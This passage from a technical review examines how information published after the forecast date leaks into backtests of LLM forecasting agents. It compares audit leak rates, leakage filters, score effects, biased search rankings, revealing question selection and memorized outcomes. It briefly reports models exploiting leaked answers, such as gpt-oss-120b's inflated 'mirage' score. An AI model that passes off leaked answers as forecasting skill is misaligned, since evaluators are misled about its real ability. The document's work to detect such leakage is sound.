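The 15% figure is consistent with another team's experience with the same engine. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays news day by day, reports that later information got past Brave's date filter through updated articles and the ranking of results. Its agents used a stored collection of news instead of live search.

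Leak rates can be calculated from Chai and colleagues' test of the Agentic Time Machine, although they don't publish one. Labelers marked 26 of 150 search outputs (17%) and 41 of 150 page visits (27%) as leaks. Among the items the filter let through, 2 of 122 search outputs (1.6%) and none of 95 page visits were leaks. These samples are small, so the true rate among the search outputs that passed could be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. It is unclear whether a search output means a single snippet or a list of up to ten.

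Ma and colleagues report a leak rate of 1.37% for Tavily, which is also a rate after filtering. They don't report the rate before the leakage filter. Tao and colleagues found a rate of 18% on Tavily, which gives a rough idea of what the unfiltered rate might have been, although the two studies used different questions and judges.

Alur and colleagues report a similar figure, 1.65%, for search results that no leakage filter had screened. Their judge runs only after the forecast is finished, and nothing else in the system they describe screens the text of search results before the agents read it. They removed flagged responses only in a separate check of how much leaks affected the score. The 1.65% therefore describes searches with a date limit and, at most, a short list of blocked pages, since they don't say whether they blocked those pages before or after the audit.

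The rate may have been so low without a leakage filter partly because the judge looked for clear evidence that the forecaster knew the outcome, which is much rarer than a mention of any later event. The better of the two search services also answers questions directly, so its responses probably contain less incidental text than a full page. The 1.65% figure is also probably too low, since reweighting the hand-checked sample gives about 3.1%.

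In the same report, the rate was much higher when gpt-oss-120b made the forecasts, with 17.09% of the search queries leaking information about the event. These queries affected 57% of the prediction-market benchmark, so Alur and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use it to evaluate the model. Because the forecasting model writes the queries, the leak rate can differ between models that use the same search engine.

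It's hard to know how much of the increase came from the model. The main audit appears to have used ForecastBench questions, and Alur and colleagues don't give a rate for their usual model, OpenAI's o3, on the prediction-market set. They also don't say whether they adjusted the 17.09% for false alarms. If they didn't, the comparable figure is the 5.35% of responses that the judge flagged in the main audit.

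### The rates side by side

The table leaves out the unfiltered searches of Tao and colleagues, because a backtest would normally use at least a date filter.

| Audit and engine | Boundary day | What counts as a leak | Documents checked | Filtering before the check | Who labeled | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues, Google | Day the question opened | Any later information | 38,879 pages | Date | gpt-oss-120b | 33.2% |
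| El Lahib and colleagues, DuckDuckGo | Day the question opened | Any later information | 34,454 pages | Date | gpt-oss-120b | 34.5% |
| Tao and colleagues, Exa | Last recording before the event | Any later information | Results for 60 questions | Date | A language model | 27% |
| Tao and colleagues, Tavily | Last recording before the event | Any later information | Results for 60 questions | Date | A language model | 18% |
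| Tao and colleagues, Serper | Last recording before the event | Any later information | Results for 60 questions | Date | A language model | 17% |
| Chai and colleagues, page visits | Day before the event, in one example | The answer, or later content | 150 page visits | None on the page text | Unidentified labelers | 27% |
| Chai and colleagues, Google | Day before the event, in one example | The answer, or later content | 150 search outputs | Date | Unidentified labelers | 17% |
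| Chai and colleagues, Google | Day before the event, in one example | The answer, or later content | 122 search outputs | Date and content | Unidentified labelers | 1.6% |
| Murphy, Brave | Day forecasts were due | A specific later event | 2,272 results | Date | Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.0% |
| Murphy, Brave | Day forecasts were due | A specific later event | 1,375 results | Date and content | Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
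| Alur and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b forecasting | Five dates per market | Knowledge of the outcome | Queries, number not given | Date | A language model | 17.09% |
| Alur and colleagues, main audit | July 21, 2024, in their examples | Knowledge of the outcome | 4,411 responses | Date | A language model, adjusted using human labels | 1.65% (3.1% after reweighting) |
| Ma and colleagues, Tavily | Day before resolution | A realized later fact | 10,000 results | Date and content | GPT 6.1 Sol; people confirmed the flags | 1.37% |

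### Why 33%, 15% and 1.5% can all be right

The 15% and the 1.5% come from the same run, before and after Murphy's leakage filter, so they don't conflict.

The 33% from El Lahib and colleagues' Google audit and Murphy's 15% both describe results filtered only by date, but the audits differed in ways that should all make the 33% higher. El Lahib and colleagues set the boundary at the day the question opened, and some of their questions date from 2021, while all of Murphy's audited questions had a forecast date in October 2025. El Lahib and colleagues also counted any later information, including a copyright line. Murphy counted only information about a specific event that someone observed.

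The amount of text also affects the leak rate. The Google judge read up to about 5,800 words of a page, while Murphy's agent received short extracts, and a longer text is more likely to contain a recent addition. Consistent with this, Chai and colleagues found leaks in 27% of the page visits they sampled and 17% of the search outputs, although the agent chose which pages to open.

No audit has changed these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. The best evidence comes from the trend by year, where restricting the Google audit to questions from 2025 lowers its rate to 26.6% and closes about a third of the gap.

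A stricter definition of a leak can lower the reported rate as much as a leakage filter does. If only pages that reveal the answer counted, the Google rate would fall from 33% to about 1% with no extra filtering. Readers therefore can't tell from a 1% leak rate that a developer's filter works unless they also know what counted as a leak.

### From documents to questions

The question exposure rate is the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one leaked document. A low document leak rate can still expose many questions, because an agent reads many documents for each one. If a fraction p of documents are leaks and an agent reads m documents per question, then

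question exposure rate = 1 − (1 − p)^m,

provided that leaks occur independently. The term (1 − p)^m is the chance that all m documents are clean. At a leak rate of 1.5%, an agent that reads 5 documents has about a 7% chance of meeting a leak, and an agent that reads 100 has a 78% chance.

Murphy's agent received about 18 results for each question it searched, so the formula predicts that 24% of those questions had a leak. The auditing model flagged at least one result for 14 of 76, or 18.4%. Two other audits allow a similar comparison:

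| Audit | Leak rate | Documents per question | Predicted exposure | Reported exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, results after filtering | 1.5% | 18 | 24% | 18.4% |
| El Lahib and colleagues, answer-revealing Google pages | About 1.1% | 99 | 66% | 41.0% |
| Alur and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b forecasting | 17.09% of queries | At least 10 queries | At least 85% | 57% |

The Google leak rate is the rough estimate given above. The table's entry for Alur and colleagues is based on the assumption that each of the ten agents the system normally runs made at least one query.

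In all three cases, fewer questions were exposed than the formula predicts, which suggests that leaks cluster on certain questions. Chance alone is unlikely to explain even the small difference in Murphy's audit. If 21 flags fell at random on 76 questions with equal numbers of results, they would land on 14 or fewer less than 1% of the time. Some questions probably had many more results than others, which would account for part of the clustering.

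The formula also shows how much filtering it takes to protect most questions. Before Murphy's leakage filter ran, each searched question had about 30 results and the leak rate was 15%, so the formula predicts that 99% of questions were exposed. With the leak rate cut by 90% and the number of results by about 40%, it still predicts that 24% would be exposed.

Exposure rates also depend on which questions are counted. Murphy's 18.4% covers only the questions for which the agent searched the web. The rate across all 200 questions in the audited set was 7.0%, because the agent forecast the others without searching. The 18.4% rate is the right one for judging the search setup, and the 7.0% rate is the right one for judging the whole benchmark.

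The distinction matters more with repeated attempts. Ma and colleagues publish no exposure rate, but in the runs of four of their models, about seven results per attempt passed the leakage filter. At a leak rate of 1.37%, about 9% of attempts would include a leak. The full benchmark has 81 attempts at each question, so by the formula nearly every question would be exposed at least once. Both figures would be lower if leaks were clustered. The rate per attempt is the useful one for a single model's score.

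### Which evaluations check content

Many evaluations have no published leak rate because nobody checked the text the system retrieved. Ma and colleagues compare ten benchmarks and forecasting systems on whether they check this text, and give no credit for a date restriction alone. The check doesn't apply to two of the ten, the live benchmarks ForecastBench and FutureX, because they ask about events that haven't happened yet. Of the other eight, four have no content check, three get partial credit, and only Ma and colleagues' own system gets full credit.

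The systems of Alur and colleagues, Murphy, and Chai and colleagues each received a partial grade, which their papers support. Alur and colleagues' system had no filter before the forecast, Murphy's had no human labels, and Chai and colleagues' had an answer-aware filter and unidentified labelers.

Alur and colleagues removed flagged responses only as a robustness check. Ma and colleagues get this slightly wrong when they write that the responses were removed after forecasting, which could suggest that the headline score excludes them.

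The four evaluations with no content check are FutureX-Past, Bench to the Future, *FutureSim* and the system from Danny Halawi's earlier forecasting paper. FutureX-Past is an archive of resolved questions and answers without a search component, so it has no retrieved text to check. Bench to the Future, which FutureSearch built, and *FutureSim* both search stored pages. The *FutureSim* articles come from CCNews, an archive that records when it captured each one, and the software releases them to the agent day by day. A copy saved on a given day can't include text written later, so a content check would find little unless the recorded dates were wrong.

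The missing check matters most for Halawi's system because it retrieved articles from news services by publication date, and publishers could have edited those articles afterwards. The comparison also leaves out Hsieh and colleagues' system, which relied on Google's date range.

Ma and colleagues' grades also favor their own design. Full credit requires a leakage filter that is blind to the answer and an audit with human-verified labels, both of which their system has. These requirements are sensible for a backtest on the live web. But Tao and colleagues' recorded results, all of which were online before the outcome was known, would get partial credit at best, because their judge was given the answer and they report no human labels.

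## How much leaked documents change the scores

A leak rate measures how often later information gets through, but not how much it improves the forecasts. Four teams compared scores with and without leaks, and all found large differences. Alur and colleagues, however, found almost no change when they checked whether leaks had affected their own headline result. Their benchmark probably had fewer leaks, but their checks were also weaker than they look.

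### Forecasting from leaked pages alone

El Lahib and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They took 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, each with at least one Google page that their judge had scored 4, meaning it revealed the answer. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast the questions under five conditions, which differed in the pages it received.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
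|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 (clean) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With no pages or only clean ones, the model did about as well as a forecaster who always says 50%. Fewer than five strongly leaked pages per question cut its Brier score by more than half.

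The improvement would be smaller on a typical benchmark, because this experiment included only questions with a leak. About 41% of all the questions searched on Google had a page that revealed the answer. If scores on those questions improved by 0.134, as they did here, and scores on the others didn't change, the average improvement would be about 0.055. The true figure could be higher, since many of the other questions had pages with major hints. It could also be lower, because a forecaster in an ordinary backtest receives leaked pages mixed with clean ones, which none of the five conditions tested.

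The way the pages were sorted may also exaggerate the effect. The judge knew the outcome, so a later page that pointed to the wrong answer would probably have received a low score. The leaked conditions therefore consist mostly of pages that point to the right answer. gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, so the two roles may share errors.

The mean score with only answer-revealing pages was 0.129, which is surprisingly high because a model that relies on the revealed answer should score close to zero. Half of the questions scored 0.014 or better, meaning the forecast was within about 12 percentage points of the outcome. For the mean to be 0.129, the other half must have averaged at least 0.24, which is about as bad as guessing.

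The judge probably gave some pages a 4 that didn't deserve it. The forecasting prompt may also have limited how much the pages rated 4 helped. It included statements that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied", that the snippets might be irrelevant or contradictory, and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A model that followed this prompt would discount a report that the event had already happened.

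El Lahib and colleagues attribute the better result with scores 3 and 4 together to corroboration, saying the additional pages help the model interpret the decisive ones. This is plausible, but adding the pages that scored 2 made the result worse. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.021 on 93 questions could easily be chance.

Tao and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary search results, which no judge had sorted. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.137 when it forecast from Tavily's date-filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. Both scores were far better than those of any model or the market on live evidence. The better score came with more leakage, as Exa's results revealed the outcome for 92% of questions and Tavily's for 60%.

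### Why a hint is worth so much

A page can improve a score considerably without revealing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study outcomes that leak through a model's training data, but their arithmetic also works for retrieved pages. They assume that a leak moves the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so

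improvement = honest Brier score × w(2 − w).

Suppose a forecaster who has seen no leaked information gives 30% to an event that later happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a page published after the forecast date moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the score falls to 0.1225. This drop is 75% of the improvement the forecaster would get from knowing the outcome, which would lower the score to 0. A page that moves the forecast only 30% of the way gives 51% of that improvement.

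The formula also shows that leaks help most when the honest forecast would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who already gives 95% to an event that happens can improve their score by at most 0.0025 by seeing the answer. Zhang and Stadie therefore argue that an average leak rate is the wrong measure. Two backtests with the same leak rate can have very different errors in their scores if one leaked mainly on easy questions and the other on ones with surprising outcomes.

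The formula does not account for misleading leaks. For example, if a journalist wrote after the forecast date that a bill was about to fail, and the bill then passed, retrieving that article would make the forecast worse.

### Removing the leakage filter

Ma and colleagues tested the safeguards by having four models answer the same 300 questions three times under each of three conditions: no search, search with a date filter, and search with both date and leakage filters. Scores range from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and random guessing would earn about 34.

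| Model | No search | Both filters | Date filter only | Gain from search with both filters | Further gain without the leakage filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 10.7 | 16.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 16.6 | 15.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

Adding the leakage filter to the date filter lowered scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points. In the main benchmark, where every model had both filters, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were 11.0 points apart. A reader who doesn't know how a developer filtered the search results could therefore mistake a difference in filtering for a difference between models. This comparison is slightly uncertain because the 95% interval for the smallest drop, Doubao's, extends down to 9.0 points, which is below the 11.0-point gap.

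With only a date filter, all four models scored at least 72, while the best configuration in the main benchmark, GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting, scored 68.7. Ma and colleagues warn that the two sets aren't interchangeable, because the models ran through different providers and the search worked differently. Even so, cheap models with leaks outscored the most expensive ones without them.

Leaks also made the four models harder to tell apart. Their scores were within 1.4 points of each other with the date filter alone and within 4.7 points with both filters. Qwen was last with the date filter alone and second with both. These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, but a developer choosing one of the four could have chosen differently depending on the filter.

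### Evidence that the filter should have kept

The drop can't all be attributed to leaks, because the filter also removed evidence that the models were allowed to read. It kept only 40 to 43% of the results.

Ma and colleagues reused saved search results so that the search engine's output would not change between conditions. A query that matched a recorded one returned its saved batch, and any other query returned the five saved results with the most similar wording. They did not replace results that the filter rejected. About 7 of the roughly 17 saved results for each attempt passed the filter, so filtering left the models with much less to read as well as fewer leaks.

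Most of the rejected results were probably not leaks. If the 18% leak rate that Tao and colleagues found for Tavily roughly applies here, only about three in ten of the rejected results would be leaks. The others, about seven per attempt, would be pages a forecaster could have read at the time, so the filter would have discarded about as much permitted evidence as it kept.

It is hard to say how much that evidence raised the scores. For GLM-5, the seven results that passed the filter raised the score by 10.65 points over no search. If seven more permitted results would have helped less than the first seven, losing them explains less than 10.65 points of the 16.35-point drop, and leaks account for at least 5.7 points. The same reasoning doesn't establish that leaks affected Doubao's score, because Doubao's gain from permitted evidence was larger than its drop. Leaks almost certainly helped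 Doubao, but this comparison can't show by how much.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the drop does not measure leakage alone. A better test would be to have people label a sample of the rejected results, restore the permitted ones, and run the models again. An easier option is to remove the same number of permitted results at random and see how far the score falls. Because the results are already saved, neither test would need new searches.

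### Filtering the open web

Chai and colleagues found even larger drops. They tested five models on 61 questions with unrestricted web access, then again with their leakage filter, the Agentic Time Machine. They also tested the models without web access. Each score is an average of three runs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No web access | Filtered web | Unrestricted web | Drop from filtering |
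|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 25.0 |

These drops of 25 to 37 points are not comparable with those in the previous experiment. The unrestricted web had no date filter, so the drops include the effect of leaks that even a basic backtest would have blocked. The scoring also gives 40% of the weight to the hardest questions, many of which ask for an exact number that is very hard to forecast but easy to look up. Filtering lowered the models' scores by 30 to 50 points on these questions, compared with 10 to 28 on the easiest ones, which had only a few options.

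One question asked for the highest price that Apple's shares would reach on January 23, 2026. The answer was $249.41, and with unrestricted access GPT-5.4 gave exactly that in all three attempts, which it could not plausibly have done by forecasting. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. In the second of these attempts, the agent tried to open three pages of price data, and the filter blocked two. The third showed that the previous day's high was $251.00, and the agent submitted a figure slightly below it, which was only 0.6% too high.

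This case also shows why a filter that blocks whole pages loses permitted evidence. A table of historical prices that includes January 23 also lists the days before it, so blocking the page removes the permitted prices along with the leaked one.

Judging by the hand-labeled samples, this filter removed fewer permitted pages than Ma and colleagues' filter did. But because it has access to the answer, it can favor evidence that points to a wrong answer. This may push the filtered score below what a forecaster without leaked information would have achieved and make the drop look larger.

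Even with unrestricted access, no model scored above 70. Chai and colleagues examined the failures and found that some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, searches missed others, and agents sometimes misread or distrusted a page that would have helped. An agent that retrieves a leaked page may therefore gain nothing from it, so a count of exposed questions will overstate how many forecasts changed.

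### The checks on the AIA Forecaster

When Alur and colleagues compared models for their system on their prediction-market benchmark, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.1076, better than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.1195), o3 (0.1242), GPT-5 (0.1412) and even the market prices (0.1106). They called the result a "mirage" because leaks affected 57% of the benchmark and gpt-oss-120b exploited them more effectively than the other models did. They don't report its score without the leaks.

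They were much more confident about ForecastBench, where they claim parity with superforecasters. They ran two checks there, using a version of the system without its last two steps, which had a baseline Brier score of 0.1159:

- Removing every response that the judge had flagged raised the score to 0.1161.
- Replacing the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. They call this the worst case.

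They concluded that leaks didn't materially affect performance. The first check partly supports this. About 80% of the responses it removed were false alarms, and reweighting the hand-checked sample suggests that the judge found only about a third of the leaks. But if the missed leaks helped as much as the flagged ones, removing them all would have changed the score by only about 0.0006, compared with the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters.

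This check is weak because it apparently removed individual responses rather than whole questions. Ten agents research each question separately, and several may find the same leaked page. If the judge flags only some of their responses, the others remain in the average, which may hardly change. But the caption to the results describes the check as removing all flagged questions. Removing whole questions would be a stricter test, although it would also change which questions were scored.

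The second check is not really a worst case. If the 4,411 responses in the audit cover all 498 questions, there are about nine per question, so a question with five flags had more than half its responses flagged. Suppose all nine responses leaked. A judge that finds a third of leaks would flag three on average and would reach five only about one time in seven, assuming its misses are independent, so most questions this badly contaminated would keep their forecasts. If the judge finds 64% of leaks, as the unweighted sample suggests, it would reach five about four times in five. Even then, a question with only two or three leaked responses would usually keep its forecast.

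The size of the change also suggests that the check affected very few questions. An average increase of 0.0007 across 498 questions totals about 0.35. Replacing a nearly perfect forecast with 50% adds almost 0.25, so overriding one or two such forecasts would account for it. If the overridden forecasts were only as good as the system's average, it would take two or three.

According to the caption, which again differs from the text, the check covered all flagged questions. If so, many more forecasts would have changed, and the small increase would mean the original forecasts on those questions were hardly better than 50%. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's prompt, which introduces each case as a very confident prediction that turned out to be correct.

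A more reassuring result in the same report is that search improved the agents' average score on ForecastBench by 0.0090, from 0.1230 to 0.1140. That gain reflects everything the agents found, permitted or not, so leaks could have improved the forecasts by more than that only if the permitted evidence made them worse. Leaks would have to supply more than a third of the gain to account for the agents' whole lead over the superforecasters.

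However, the checks left out two steps of the full system. These steps make it more accurate, but they could also turn one agent's leak into a confident final forecast. First, a supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts and runs more searches to resolve them. If only one agent found the answer, the supervisor might find the same page. A statistical correction then moves the forecast further from 50%, for example from 65% to roughly 75%.

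The checks make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the system's performance, but they don't show that the effect on the final score was below 0.001. A stronger check would rerun the full system on every question with at least one confirmed leak, with the leaked material withheld.

### How few leaked questions it takes

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of how much leakage the system of Alur and colleagues had. If leaks change the forecasts on some share of the questions, the average score improves by

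share of questions × (honest Brier score − leaked Brier score).

Suppose a system scores 0.12 on average without leaks, and 0.01 on questions whose answers have leaked. Each leak then improves the score on that question by 0.11 on average. If 3.1% of questions leaked, or about 15 on a benchmark of 498, the overall score would improve by 0.0034, which is the difference between the system's 0.1076 and the superforecasters' 0.1110.

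The result depends on which questions leak and how much the system learns. The table shows how many leaked questions would produce the same gain of 0.0034 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Honest score | Leaked score | Share of questions needed | Questions out of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts of 50%, full lookup | 0.25 | 0 | 1.4% | 7 |
| Same effect as in the 93-question experiment | 0.242 | 0.108 | 2.5% | 13 |
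| Average questions, near-complete lookup | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.1% | 15 |
| Average questions, hint moves the forecast halfway | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3.8% | 19 |
| Average questions, one agent in ten sees the answer | 0.12 | 0.097 | 15% | 74 |
| Easy questions, full lookup | 0.02 | 0 | 17% | 85 |

The row for one agent in ten assumes that the system averages its agents' forecasts. The agent that has seen the answer moves the average a tenth of the way to the outcome, which gives 19% of the full improvement by Zhang and Stadie's formula. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of a leak that only one agent finds, but not of a page that turns up in every agent's searches.

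These shares refer to questions on which a leak changed the forecast, so they can't be compared directly with a document leak rate. A system could retrieve leaked documents for 20% of questions and gain very little if most of the documents gave only minor hints about outcomes it already expected, or it could gain 0.0034 from a few pages about surprising events.

The lead in this example is small enough to be chance (Alur and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15), so losing it would not by itself disprove their claim of parity.

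## Leaks that reading the documents cannot reveal

Later information can shape a forecast even when every retrieved page passes the audit. Later events may have affected which old pages the search engine ranked first or which questions the evaluator chose, and the model may have learned the outcome in training. Some teams therefore check the forecasts themselves, or compare backtest scores with scores that leaks could not have improved.

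### Old pages in a new order

A date filter limits a search to old pages, but today's search engine still ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the second result was an article about how the Electoral College works. The article may contain no information from after the cutoff, but it is an odd match for the query unless the ranking reflects the events at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

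Paleka and colleagues credit the idea to Branwen, who raised it in the 2024 dispute over FiveThirtyNine. Suppose Israel attacks Iran. Earlier articles that predicted an attack now look more important and may rise in the search rankings, while those that predicted restraint may fall or disappear. If ten articles had predicted each outcome, a search today might return eight that predicted an attack and two that predicted restraint. An agent would reasonably raise its probability of an attack, and an auditor who read all ten results would find only genuine predictions from before the forecast date.

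Nobody has measured how much this helps forecasters. Paleka and colleagues present their examples as strong hypotheses because proof would require the ranking from the earlier date. The institute, for instance, might have ranked well in 2018 too. Tao and colleagues' live recordings now provide such rankings for 150 questions. Someone could repeat those searches, discard every leaked page, and check whether the remaining pages favor the true outcome more than the original results did.

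The suggested remedies make search worse. Paleka and colleagues propose ranking pages by simple word counts, or with an old embedding model (software that matches texts by meaning). *FutureSim* uses an embedding model from mid-2025 to search news up to early 2026, so the ranking can't draw on the events its agents are forecasting. An answer-aware leakage filter may create the opposite bias to a ranking that draws on later events, because it removes predictions that came true, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

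### Questions that give away their answers

Backtests usually include only questions that have resolved, and that selection can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the question could not have resolved that way until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

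A question with a long deadline can also leak its answer by appearing in a dataset of resolved questions. The dataset from Danny Halawi's forecasting paper contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The question could not have resolved to no before 2036, so its presence in the dataset implies a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

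If a forecaster worked out the answer to 3.8% of questions and would otherwise have forecast 50% on them, its average Brier score would improve by about 0.0095. That is almost three times the lead that Alur and colleagues' system had over the superforecasters on ForecastBench, though ForecastBench uses different questions. A model told that it is 2023 may not make the deduction, but a developer who tunes a system on such questions could still teach it that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve yes.

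Questions written from news reports after the event have a different flaw, because reporters cover what happened much more than what didn't and include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question in a generated dataset was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is similarly overspecific, though they call this judgment subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer its yes/no questions with over 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

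That dataset included altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, which were meant to prevent this. A more reliable rule is to admit a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule excludes the Sudan question whatever happened there. An evaluator can also train a simple classifier on the question text alone, and investigate further if its accuracy is much better than chance.

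### Later facts in the reasoning

The remaining leak is the model's training, from which it may have learned answers that no retrieved document contains. Paleka and colleagues point out that companies publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when a model becomes unreliable, not to help evaluators separate training data from test data. A stated cutoff may cover only the main training text and not the newer facts in user feedback collected later. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

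Evaluators can also check what the model writes for information from after the forecast date. Murphy scans the reasoning traces for such events, dates and outcomes, but doesn't report how many it found. It also cautions that a trace without them doesn't rule out leakage from training. For example, a model can remember who won an election, give that candidate a high probability, and justify it with polls from before the vote.

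*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) makes this kind of check more systematic. A language model splits the written rationale for a forecast into individual factual claims. The method then finds when each claim became public, searching the web if necessary, and marks claims that became public after the forecast date as leaked. It also estimates how much each claim influenced the forecast, since a leaked claim that didn't change the forecast matters less.

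They measure influence with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The forecasting model answers the question again and again, each time seeing only some of the claims. A claim's Shapley value, φ, is the average change in the prediction's score when that claim is added, over every order in which the claims could appear. With eight claims or fewer they test every combination, and with more they test a sample. The final measure is

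influence-weighted leakage = sum of |φ| for leaked claims / sum of |φ| for all claims.

One question asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned over a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a forecast date of September 1, 2018. The model's rationale contained seven claims, four of them about a settlement announced on September 29. The model had dated three of these four to late August, and the date check corrected those dates. Leaked claims accounted for 46.2% of the influence, and the most influential was that the $20 million fine exceeded the question's threshold.

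The method can miss leaks because claims classified as timeless definitions skip the date check. In the same example, the classifier put three events from August 2018 in that category, including the tweet itself. Those events happened before the forecast date, but a leaked event with the same wrong label would go undetected.

### What the claim check found

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterward. The models should not have been able to remember the outcomes of the newer questions. The table gives influence-weighted leakage for Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in that order.

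| Setup | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.2%, 2.7%, 1.0% | 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 8.9%, 4.7% | 16.7%, 17.0%, 18.5% |
| Date-filtered search, with leaked claims removed | 1.8%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 2.7%, 4.2% |

The newer questions separate leaks in retrieved documents from leaks in training. Without search, almost none of the influence came from leaked claims, and the paper attributes that small amount to invented facts that happened to have late dates. With search, the share from leaked claims rose to about 17%, so the paper concludes that these claims must have come from retrieved documents.

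That is probably true of most of them, but the 17% may be too high. The check treats vague dates cautiously, so it counts a claim about "2023" as becoming public on December 31 of that year. It may also find only a recent article about an older fact. These errors would rarely affect claims from memory, which mostly concern events well before the forecast date. They are much more likely with search results from the weeks just before it, so the low rates without search don't show that the check is accurate for retrieved claims.

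The low rates in the last row may also understate how much leakage remains. The system that removes leaked claims uses the same categories and nearly the same date check as the evaluation that measures what is left, so both can miss the same leaks.

Removing a claim also does not remove the model's knowledge behind it. In one test, Qwen had to rank five healthcare stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019. Without search, it ranked them perfectly, with the vaccine maker Moderna first, and its rationale cited the pandemic. When a self-review removed the most explicit later facts, influence-weighted leakage fell from 55.7% to 30.5%, but only the last two stocks in the ranking changed places. A model that remembers an outcome may also give the same forecast whichever claims it is given. The Shapley values then do little to explain why the forecast was right.

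The claim check can expose a leaked page that a document audit missed if the forecaster repeats the leaked fact, but it can't detect a biased ranking, because every claim drawn from an old article would have an acceptable date.

### When every model is confident and right

It takes less work to ignore the reasoning and look for suspiciously good forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search. Spiro counted a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. This flagged 154 questions, or 27.1%.

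Easy questions can produce the same confident answers as leaks. The Metaculus crowd, which forecast before the outcomes were known, had a Brier score of 0.084 on all the questions and 0.100 after Spiro removed the flagged ones, so its score on the flagged questions must have been about 0.04. People found those questions much easier than the rest, so many of the models' confident answers may not have depended on leaks.

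The published scores also suggest that some of the 154 flagged questions may not have met the stated criterion, which required every model to be within five percentage points of the outcome. Forecasts that close have a Brier score of at most 0.0025, but GPT-4o's averages with and without the flagged questions imply a score of about 0.024 on them.

Removing flagged questions also makes an honest forecaster look worse. Suppose three honest models each give 97% to the same 100 events, and 97 of the events happen. The rule removes the 97 correct forecasts and keeps the three wrong ones, which raises each model's Brier score from 0.029 to 0.94. Spiro used the flags to check whether the models' errors were still correlated on the remaining questions, and reported results with and without the flagged questions. That is a reasonable use, but the score on the remaining questions is not a leak-free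 estimate of skill.

The rule also misses any outcome that only one or two of the models have memorized. It would be more useful for choosing which forecasts to investigate, especially if limited to questions where the crowd was unsure or wrong. Even then, a confident, correct forecast may be the result of good forecasting rather than a leak.

### Why scores alone can't separate leakage from skill

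Evaluators often test for memorized outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff, and they suspect leakage if it does much better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this test can fail badly. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score.

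The likely reason is recency. A model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff than about the world a year later, so it should forecast nearer events better. Zhang and Stadie write the problem as

observed error = honest error − improvement from leakage.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.15 on later ones. Leakage could explain the whole difference, but so could recency. Leakage could also have improved the score on the earlier questions by more than the difference, for example from 0.20 to 0.10. The backtest gives only the final score of 0.10. Adding questions would make that score more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it is due to skill, recency or leakage.

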